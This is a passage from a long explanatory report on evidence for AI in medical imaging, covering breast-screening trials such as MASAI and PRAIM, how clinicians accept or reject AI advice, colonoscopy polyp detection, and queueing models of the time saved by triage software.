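
They were right about that. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, a trial needs roughly

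n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

women in each group. With rates of 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000, n is about 590,000, which is eleven times the size of MASAI's groups.

The reports also emphasised that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). All three differences favour AI and may be real. But Gommers and colleagues reported them without statistical tests, and even the largest, 43 against 59, would arise by chance about one time in nine.

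Interval cancers may also be hard to prevent. Only 20% to 30% of them show highly suspicious signs when researchers look back at the earlier mammograms. Some of the others were probably too small to see, or not yet there. In retrospective studies, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which might have suggested a much larger reduction than the best estimate of 12%. But a high score can prevent an interval cancer only if a radiologist then sees a reason to recall the woman.

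MASAI did show that a programme using AI to drop most second readings found 29% more cancers at screening (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with no change in specificity. The programme is very unlikely to have raised the interval cancer rate by 20% or more.

### Where the extra cancers came from

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The women were assigned to the groups at random, so both should have started with nearly the same amount of cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed a total of 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other.

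Some of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others may be cancers that would never have caused any trouble, and a woman with one of those gets unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. This is overdiagnosis, and a two-year trial can't distinguish it from early detection.

Sensitivity can't separate them either, because both raise it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and the rest from the fall in interval cancers, which may be due to chance.

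The types of extra cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread beyond the duct or gland where they started. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in those. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade.

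### Routine use in Germany

PRAIM, a German study, followed AI in ordinary use on an even larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged the least suspicious 57% as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the model rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the verdict or dismiss the alert.

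Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram. A mammogram belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. This is how people use tools in real life, but it means the two groups contained different mammograms.

Some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Their usual software could enlarge all four images together and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. This left more of the suspicious mammograms, and more of the cancers, in the group without AI, so a simple comparison would understate how many cancers radiologists found with AI. Eisemann and colleagues described the selection bias as "severe" and had to replace their original analysis plan.

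The new method gave the most weight to mammograms that were equally likely to be in either group, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. It changed the results a lot.

| | AI, raw | No AI, raw | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

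In the raw figures, radiologists using AI found 8% more cancers and recalled 16% more women. After adjustment, they found 18% more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. The adjustment has a good rationale and passed several checks, including one that looked for an effect where there should have been none. But some bias would remain if radiologists also chose or avoided the AI for certain kinds of difficult image. MASAI didn't need this adjustment because it assigned mammograms to the AI at random.

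The safety net gives more direct evidence. It led radiologists to reconsider 1,077 mammograms they had first judged clear, 204 of which were from women with cancer. These cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that they would otherwise have been missed, which is probably a little too strong, because the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

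PRAIM gives more reason than MASAI to worry about overdiagnosis. The adjusted rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, a 68% increase, while invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. So more than half of the extra cancers were in situ, compared with under a third in MASAI. PRAIM had no figures yet for interval cancers.

### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

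An earlier kind of software, computer-aided detection (CAD), had a similar problem. CAD marked suspicious spots on mammograms for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved it for mammograms since 1998 (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*), and it spread through American clinics over the following decade.

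Large studies in 2007 and 2015 found that computer-aided detection (CAD) had not made screening more accurate. In the 2007 study, by Fenton and colleagues, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after clinics installed CAD, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though this increase could have been due to chance. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. According to Lång and colleagues, CAD also increased false alarms and costs, and nobody could justify using it in screening.

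Today's systems learn from examples, whereas engineers designed much of the older CAD software around features they expected cancers to have. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 mammograms, including earlier images of cancers that radiologists had missed. The new systems also score the whole mammogram, so a programme can use them to decide who reads each one. CAD could only add marks for a radiologist to consider. In MASAI, readers saw marks on only about 30% of mammograms, to avoid distracting them.

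Testing has also come earlier than it did with CAD, which American clinics bought years before learning that it didn't help. Sweden ran a randomised trial of AI early, although Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Lång and colleagues warn that the new software may still be oversensitive to calcifications, the specks of calcium that often accompany in situ cancer.

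### Other countries

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on 115,973 stored mammograms and then on 9,266 new ones in a silent run at 12 London sites. On the stored images, the model's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them. Both figures are much lower than the 80% in MASAI, but Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed over the next 39 months, including those found at the next screening. When they counted only cancers found at the original screening, the model's sensitivity was 91.3%.

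In the silent run, the model flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The model still ranked mammograms as well as before (AUROC 0.98), but the team had set its threshold using images from 2016 and was now applying it to images from 2023. After they raised the threshold, the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, still well above the human rates. If the AI had gone live with the original threshold, the arbitrators who settle disagreements between readers would have had far more cases to review.

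*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, includes figures from a before-and-after comparison of routine AI use in Denmark. Detection rose by 17%, reading workload fell by 34% and false positives fell by 32%. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM had nearly as large a fall in false positives. The Danish programme may have used the AI better, but other changes between the two periods could also have contributed.

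In South Korea, a single radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that cancer detection in a prospective study there was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study the review also covers, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Pooling these two studies with MASAI gives 13% more cancers, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using that figure because the studies tested different uses of AI. In Korea it supported a single reader, while in ScreenTrustCAD it replaced one of two.

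The Korean study is the best guide to the United States, where a single reader is also the norm. Clinics with one reader have no second reading to drop, so MASAI's 44% saving doesn't apply to them. American clinics could still gain from better detection, but the models may not do as well on American images. Altobelli and colleagues describe one study in which algorithms performed better on Swedish mammograms than on American ones.

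### What is still unknown

No study has shown that AI-supported screening prevents deaths from breast cancer. Deaths are rarer than interval cancers and come years later, so a trial that measured them would need to be much larger and longer than MASAI. Finding small invasive cancers earlier should help, but more detection doesn't always lead to fewer interval cancers, let alone fewer deaths. Lång and colleagues cite tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

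Later screening rounds will give better evidence about overdiagnosis. If AI mostly finds cancers early, the women in MASAI's AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening. If their rate stays the same, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless. The first round may also have found unusually many cancers, because a more sensitive test picks up a backlog that earlier rounds missed.

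It isn't clear how far MASAI's results apply to other products and populations. The trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre, and it didn't record women's ethnicity. Recall rates can differ even between machines from the same manufacturer. The Google model would have recalled 6.3% of women on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on a newer one. Radiologists might also come to rely too much on the software after years of use.

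Newer software won't necessarily reduce interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of one system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one.

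A British trial called EDITH should settle several of these questions. The National Health Service has begun recruiting for it, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The planned enrolment is 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The trial will randomly assign each clinic day one of three procedures: two human readers, one human reader with AI as the second, or AI sorting mammograms much as in MASAI. It will also randomly assign each centre one of several AI products, allowing comparisons between vendors.

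EDITH's main outcomes are cancers detected and women recalled. Data on interval cancers will take at least three more years after enrolment ends, which is scheduled for late 2028. Even then, the trial may not show clearly whether AI reduces interval cancers. British women are screened every three years, and in Kelly and colleagues' data about 2.9 per 1,000 had an interval cancer. At that rate, with 220,000 women in each group, EDITH would have at best a 60% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

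## Measuring how accurate clinicians are with AI beside them

Radiologists in MASAI made every recall decision themselves, so the trial measured how they performed with AI. For most clinical tools, the accuracy of the doctor and AI together matters most to patients, because the doctor makes the diagnosis and the AI only advises. The model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to this. A model that is right 95% of the time adds nothing if the doctor would have got those cases right anyway, and it does harm if the doctor accepts its errors in the other 5%.

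### From the model's score to the doctor's

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied the use of AI in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn into cancer. They asked 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, to look for early cancer in recorded videos. For half the videos, the endoscopists gave a verdict alone and then another with the AI's marks on the screen. The paper reports counts for 1,034 such decisions.

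| Endoscopist alone | AI | Decisions | Endoscopist right after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 |

The endoscopists were right 69% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 85% of the time. With the AI's help, the endoscopists were right 74% of the time, which closed about a third of the gap.

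The endoscopists could have done better than the AI. In 92% of the decisions, either the endoscopist or the AI was right, so a doctor who always knew which to believe would have scored 92%. But the endoscopists could hardly tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in only 36% of the cases where it was right and in 29% of those where it was wrong.

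The gain in accuracy is roughly

gain = r × a − h × b

where r is the share of cases that the doctor gets wrong and the AI gets right, a is the share of those in which the doctor accepts the correction, h is the share that the doctor gets right and the AI gets wrong, and b is the share of those in which the doctor gives up the right answer. Here it comes to 0.23 × 0.36 − 0.07 × 0.29, or about 6 percentage points.

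A model's accuracy figure contains none of these four numbers. The formula also limits the possible gain, because r can't be larger than the doctor's own error rate. If a doctor is wrong on one case in 200, even a perfect AI can raise the doctor's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### Brain bleeds in Alabama

Radiologists at the University of Alabama at Birmingham were already close to that limit. The hospital used a commercial AI tool from Aidoc that checks head CT scans for bleeding and alerts the radiologist. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,954 scans from 2021. Radiologists worked without the AI for seven weeks in early summer and with it for just over nine weeks in the autumn.

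| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,716 | 6,238 |
| Scans showing a bleed | 735 | 1,368 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| PPV | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Average turnaround for scans showing a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant. At these rates, radiologists reading 1,000 scans, 200 of them with a bleed, would miss about two bleeds with the AI instead of three without it, and raise about six false alarms instead of two.

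Spotting a bleed is a well-defined task, and as in London's eye screening, the people already doing it were very good. They were emergency radiologists and neuroradiologists who read such scans all the time, and they were already so accurate that they had almost nothing to gain from AI, which is known as a ceiling effect. Working alone, they beat the AI working alone, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Mammography is harder, and pairs of radiologists in MASAI found only about three-quarters of the cancers, which left much more room for improvement.

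The study has some weaknesses. It was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation. A panel re-read every scan on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed but only some of the others, so the sensitivities may be too high if both missed the same bleeds. The alerts also appeared in a pop-up window outside the radiologists' worklist.

Aidoc objected that the study covered one hospital and an algorithm the company has since updated. It also described the tool as a safety net for rare cases that radiologists would otherwise miss. The study was too small to rule that out, with only about 10 missed bleeds in the first period and 15 in the second. By the formula used for MASAI, confirming that an AI had halved the number of misses would take about 3,400 bleeds in each period. A hospital could reasonably want such a safety net, but it would be paying for a benefit too small to detect in nearly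 10,000 scans.

A Korean hospital had a similar result with another company's software. In *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025), two radiologists without specialist training in brain imaging had an accuracy of 0.99 both before and after the hospital introduced the software. The software made six errors in 415 scans, and the radiologists read all six of those scans correctly. The software did change the order in which they read the scans, which may matter more than accuracy in a task like this.

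### Emergency doctors and head scans

The same kind of software looks more useful to doctors who aren't radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 15 emergency clinicians, 10 general radiologists and 5 radiographers from four British hospital trusts checked 150 stored head scans for bleeds, strokes, skull fractures and signs of pressure on the brain. They read the scans first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI tool called qER.

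With the AI, the emergency clinicians' sensitivity rose from 81% to 88%, about the level of the radiologists working without it. Across all 30 readers, sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The AUROC, the study's main measure, did not change significantly. Novak and colleagues conclude that the readers had mostly lowered their threshold for calling a scan abnormal, without becoming much better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones.

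Extra false alarms can still be acceptable if doctors also find more abnormal scans. The study had few false alarms for each extra abnormal scan found because 98 of its 150 scans were abnormal. If one scan in five were abnormal, the same changes in detection and false-alarm rates would mean about 14 more abnormal scans found per 1,000, and about 45 more false alarms. Three false alarms for each extra abnormal scan found seems acceptable when the emergency doctor is only deciding whether to act before the radiologist's report arrives. It would be less acceptable if the doctor's reading were final.

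Some of the software's weaknesses also affected the readers' results. It caught only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue, and readers got no better at finding those with its help. It raised many false alarms for strokes, and the readers' specificity for strokes fell. Every reader worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Qure.ai, which makes qER, supported the study and employs three of its authors.

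### Who gains from assistance

AI-REACT and the Alabama study suggest that less specialised doctors gain most from AI, as the formula would lead us to expect, because they make more errors for it to correct. Similarly, AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads* describes a 2026 breast imaging study that found AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of specialists.

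Clinicians who make more errors leave more for AI to correct, but they also have to recognise when its advice is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from photographs and then saw an AI's diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, 384 diagnoses went from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong. When clinicians rejected the AI's advice, they were right 32% of the time. Professors and senior residents were right in 25 of 56 rejections, and junior residents in 8 of 48.

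Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found the same problem among medical students early in their training. The weakest students gained most from AI, but the students didn't reliably distinguish helpful advice from harmful advice. So the people AI helps most may also be the least protected when the model fails, and a hospital has more reason to care about the model's error rate when it gives the tool to junior staff than when it gives it to specialists.

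### Polyps in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is the best place to check this, because researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of AI in it. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, so there is far more room to improve than with brain bleeds. The AI draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp while the doctor is looking.

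*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The three systems with the best evidence raised the detection rate by 15%, 18% and 26% in relative terms. A 15% gain would raise a doctor's detection rate from 40% to 46%.

Results from routine practice are less consistent. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* found a gain at one centre, but cites several routine-use studies that found none and two pooled analyses of such studies that disagree. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* found that the adenoma detection rate rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after a rural American-style practice began using AI. The practice had no gastroenterologists, and a family doctor and two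 general surgeons did the colonoscopies. Only one of the three doctors improved significantly, and this was another before-and-after comparison.

Some randomised trials have also found little gain. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten examiners with more than ten years' experience had a detection rate of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

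*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at four Taiwanese hospitals that already had high detection rates. Among 1,356 patients, doctors found adenomas in 58.5% with AI and 53.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

| Endoscopists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
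| Fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies | 47.9% | 58.0% |
| 2,000 or more | 55.4% | 58.7% |

With AI, the junior doctors did about as well as the senior ones. This fits a ceiling effect, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies, since a study's result will depend on how good its doctors already were. But the trial had few juniors, and the subgroup analysis was exploratory.

Trial conditions may also explain some of the disagreement. Trials can't blind doctors to the AI, because it draws boxes on their screen, and doctors who know that researchers are counting polyps may look harder. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera when they had the AI. The longer search could explain some of the extra adenomas, though finding more adenomas could also have lengthened the withdrawal. The software also can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows, such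 as one hidden behind a fold, so a doctor with poor technique will still miss it.

It is also unclear how much the extra adenomas matter. Hsu and colleagues cite figures linking each percentage-point increase in a doctor's detection rate to a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between colonoscopies. But those figures come from comparing doctors, and a doctor who finds more adenomas without AI probably finds more of every kind. In the Taiwanese trial, AI mainly increased detection of adenomas of 5 mm or less and made no difference to detection of advanced ones. Under US guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the AI group would have to return within three to five years, compared with 7.2% in the group without AI. The American Gastroenterological Association neither recommends nor discourages routine use of AI in colonoscopy.

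### Accepting wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias increases b in the formula.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten British mammogram readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently when the AI had marked nothing.

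The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% alone to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, on which the AI's highest score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when working alone, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low score reassured them.

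The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than it would be in a screening programme, so the 32-point fall is not an estimate of the effect in real screening. The overall effect could be smaller because AI errors are rarer there, but the effect of each error could be larger because readers who seldom see an AI fail have little reason to doubt it. The fall also covers only the cancers that the AI missed, and a programme gains on the ones it catches. Still, it suggests that readers are less likely to find a cancer that the AI misses.

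Better displays may help radiologists avoid following an AI's mistakes. In a study of six radiologists described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of these cases when they saw it before making up their minds, and in 17.8% when a heatmap showed which areas the AI had relied on. They always saw the heatmaps in the last round, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

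Experience offers some protection against bad AI advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians' accuracy held steady in an experiment when an AI explained its bad advice convincingly, whereas medical students were more likely to defer to it. The Korean radiologists, who were doing their ordinary work with access to patients' records, also ignored all six of the software's errors.

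### Dismissing right advice

Clinicians also reject correct AI advice, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. This gets less attention than following wrong advice but can cause more errors. In the Barrett's experiment, endoscopists ended with the wrong answer when the AI was right in 165 decisions (16% of the total). They gave up a right answer to follow the AI's wrong one in only 20. When Roser and colleagues asked them why they had disregarded the AI, they often could say only that it "did not feel right".

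The same thing seems to happen in real screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that used AI as an extra reader, a panel of radiologists discussed every mammogram that any reader had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the panel recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% of the single-radiologist group.

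This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the panel was too sceptical of the AI. The panel presumably recalled the AI-flagged women whose images looked most worrying, so the cancer rate among those it didn't recall was probably below 22%. Some of those mammograms may have had no sign of cancer that a person could see. Data on interval cancers should show how many cancers the panel dismissed.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, offer an explanation of why advice is hard to use well. In their experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's reading as independent of their own. If both readings are based on the same shadow on the image, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

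In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), clinicians reading prostate scans did better with AI than without it, but still worse than the AI alone. Showing them their own and the AI's scores from an earlier round made no significant difference, so this kind of feedback doesn't seem to close the gap.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half and others almost none. The fall could mean that they had learned to trust a good tool or that they had stopped checking it, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two. To find out, a hospital would need an independent reading of a sample of the cases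 where the radiologist and the AI agreed.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Doctors who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is an observational study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

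The detection rate in these unassisted colonoscopies fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Critics replied that something other than lost skill could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may find less when they are busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures.

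The colonoscopies done with AI in the same months had a detection rate of 25.3%, also lower than the rate before AI arrived. The rates with and without AI could both have fallen because of a heavier workload, a different mix of patients, or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

Two other studies are somewhat reassuring. In the Barrett's experiment, endoscopists who saw the AI first and then worked without it became less confident but no less accurate, though the experiment tested only the immediate effect. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors used AI on about half their patients for almost three years, and their detection rate without it was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second. The trial had no baseline from before the doctors began using the AI, so it would have missed a fall in the first few weeks.

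Researchers could settle the question by randomising doctors instead of patients, so that some use AI for a year or more and others don't, and then testing both groups without AI. Trainees would be the most important group to test, because they may never acquire the skill that the Polish doctors might have lost.

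## Measuring the time saved in reading and reporting

A radiologist who is no more accurate with AI may still get to urgent scans sooner or finish each one faster. Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans, and other tools shorten the work on each scan, for example by drafting the report. MASAI instead saved time by dropping 44% of the readings. Reordering gets some patients' scans read sooner but delays others, and the time it can save those patients depends mostly on the length of the queue. Shorter readings help everyone in the queue, but may save only a few seconds per scan.

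### A queue with one radiologist

Many radiology departments read scans in the order they arrive, and doctors' urgency labels are often incomplete or vague, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how waiting times change when software moves some scans to the front.

Suppose one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan on average, the software flags 10% of scans, and the radiologist always finishes the scan in hand before opening a flagged one. Write T for the average reading time, f for the share of scans flagged, and ρ for the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up. At five scans an hour, reading takes 50 minutes of every hour, so ρ is 5/6. The average wait before the radiologist opens a scan is then:

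Without AI: ρT / (1 − ρ)

Flagged scans: ρT / (1 − fρ)

Unflagged scans: ρT / ((1 − ρ)(1 − fρ))

These are special cases of formulas in *The M/G/1 priority system*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology. The ρT in the numerator is the average wait for the reading already in progress. The radiologist is busy with probability ρ when a new scan arrives, and the current reading then has an average of T minutes left. That average is a full ten minutes because the formulas assume that reading times vary a lot, with many short readings and a few very long ones, and a new scan is more likely to arrive during a long one. If every reading took exactly ten minutes, all the waits would be half as long.

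In the queue, a flagged scan waits only for the flagged scans ahead of it, of which there are few. An unflagged scan waits for every scan ahead of it and for any flagged scan that arrives in the meantime.

Patients with the disease belong to both groups, because the AI misses some of them. If its sensitivity is Se, their average wait is

Se × (wait for flagged scans) + (1 − Se) × (wait for unflagged scans)

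The table gives the results for a busy clinic and a quiet one, with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Average wait in minutes | Five scans an hour | Two scans an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without AI | 50 | 5 |
| Flagged scans | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Unflagged scans | 54.5 | 5.2 |
| Patients with the disease, with AI | 13.6 | 3.6 |

The software saves patients with the disease about 36 minutes in the busy clinic and less than a minute and a half in the quiet one, although its accuracy is the same in both.

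Waits grow steeply as a radiologist nears full capacity. Odoni (2006), in the MIT lecture *Queueing Systems*, illustrates this with a runway that can handle 48 aircraft an hour. Adding 1% more traffic lengthens the average wait by about 3% when 30 aircraft an hour use the runway, and by 19% when 45 do. In the busy clinic, an extra scan every two hours would raise the average wait without AI from 50 minutes to 110. A small change in workload or staffing can therefore affect the time saved more than a large change in the software.

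Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears triage software for sale, built a more detailed model in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). It allows for a second radiologist, for emergencies that override the AI, and for scans that take longer to read when the patient has the disease. The most important difference is that the modelled radiologist stops reading a scan when a flagged one arrives and returns to the first afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that some radiologists would rather finish the scan they are reading, but say that many of these tools are designed for flagged scans to be read immediately.

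The predicted saving is larger if radiologists interrupt the reading in progress to open a flagged scan. In the busy clinic above, flagged scans would then wait less than a minute, and patients with the disease would wait 6.4 minutes instead of 13.6. In the quiet clinic, patients with the disease would wait 0.9 minutes instead of 3.6, because most of the wait there is for the reading in progress. Not every radiologist interrupts, and not every radiologist finishes the current scan first, so a hospital that relies on a predicted saving should know which rule the prediction is based on.

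In the FDA researchers' example, one radiologist is busy 80% of the time, a tenth of patients have the disease, and the AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%. Patients with the disease then wait about 36 minutes less. The paper's text gives the saving in such a clinic as about an hour, which can't be right because the average wait without AI would be only 40 minutes.

The threshold for flagging scans also matters, because false alarms go to the front of the queue along with real findings. If the software flagged every scan, the order would be the same as without it and nobody would save any time.

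### Lung clots in Chicago

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the FDA and the University of Chicago, compared the model with a real deployment. It analyzed 11,252 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, taken at one academic hospital between January 2018 and April 2022. Of these, 1,683 showed a clot. Partway through that period, the hospital installed triage software from Aidoc, which also made the brain-bleed tool used at the Alabama hospital. The study measured turnaround from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

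| Scans showing a clot | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Average turnaround before AI | 68.9 minutes | 44.8 minutes |
| Average turnaround with AI | 46.7 minutes | 42.0 minutes |
| Time saved (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 minutes (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Time saved, predicted by the model | 29.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The off-hours saving was not statistically significant, and the median turnaround in those hours rose from 24.7 minutes to 26.0. In working hours, the median fell from 35.4 minutes to 22.4. The average fell further because the longest waits shortened most. Before the AI, one clot scan in 40 took more than seven hours to report. Afterwards, one in 40 took more than three hours and 20 minutes.

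Queueing theory predicts the difference between day and night. A new scan of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them, and the average reading took a little over six minutes. Three radiologists would therefore have been busy about 95% of the time during working hours and about 64% at other times.

The agreement between the predicted and observed savings is less impressive than it looks. The hospital's records don't show how many radiologists were available at any moment, and the radiologists said there were usually three or four. The predictions in the table are for three radiologists. With four, the model predicts almost no saving during working hours, and with two on duty off-hours it predicts a saving of nearly an hour. So the model can reproduce the Chicago results with a plausible number of radiologists, but a hospital that had to guess the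 number beforehand could have got a very different forecast.

This was also a before-and-after comparison. The period before the AI lasted 23 months and the period after it 29, so the AI was introduced around the end of 2019. Nearly all of the second period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably changed the number of scans, the staffing and the mix of patients. The share of scans showing a clot rose from 13.3% to 16.2%. The paper gives turnaround only for scans that showed a clot, so readers can't check whether it also fell for scans without one, most of which the software left where they were in the queue.

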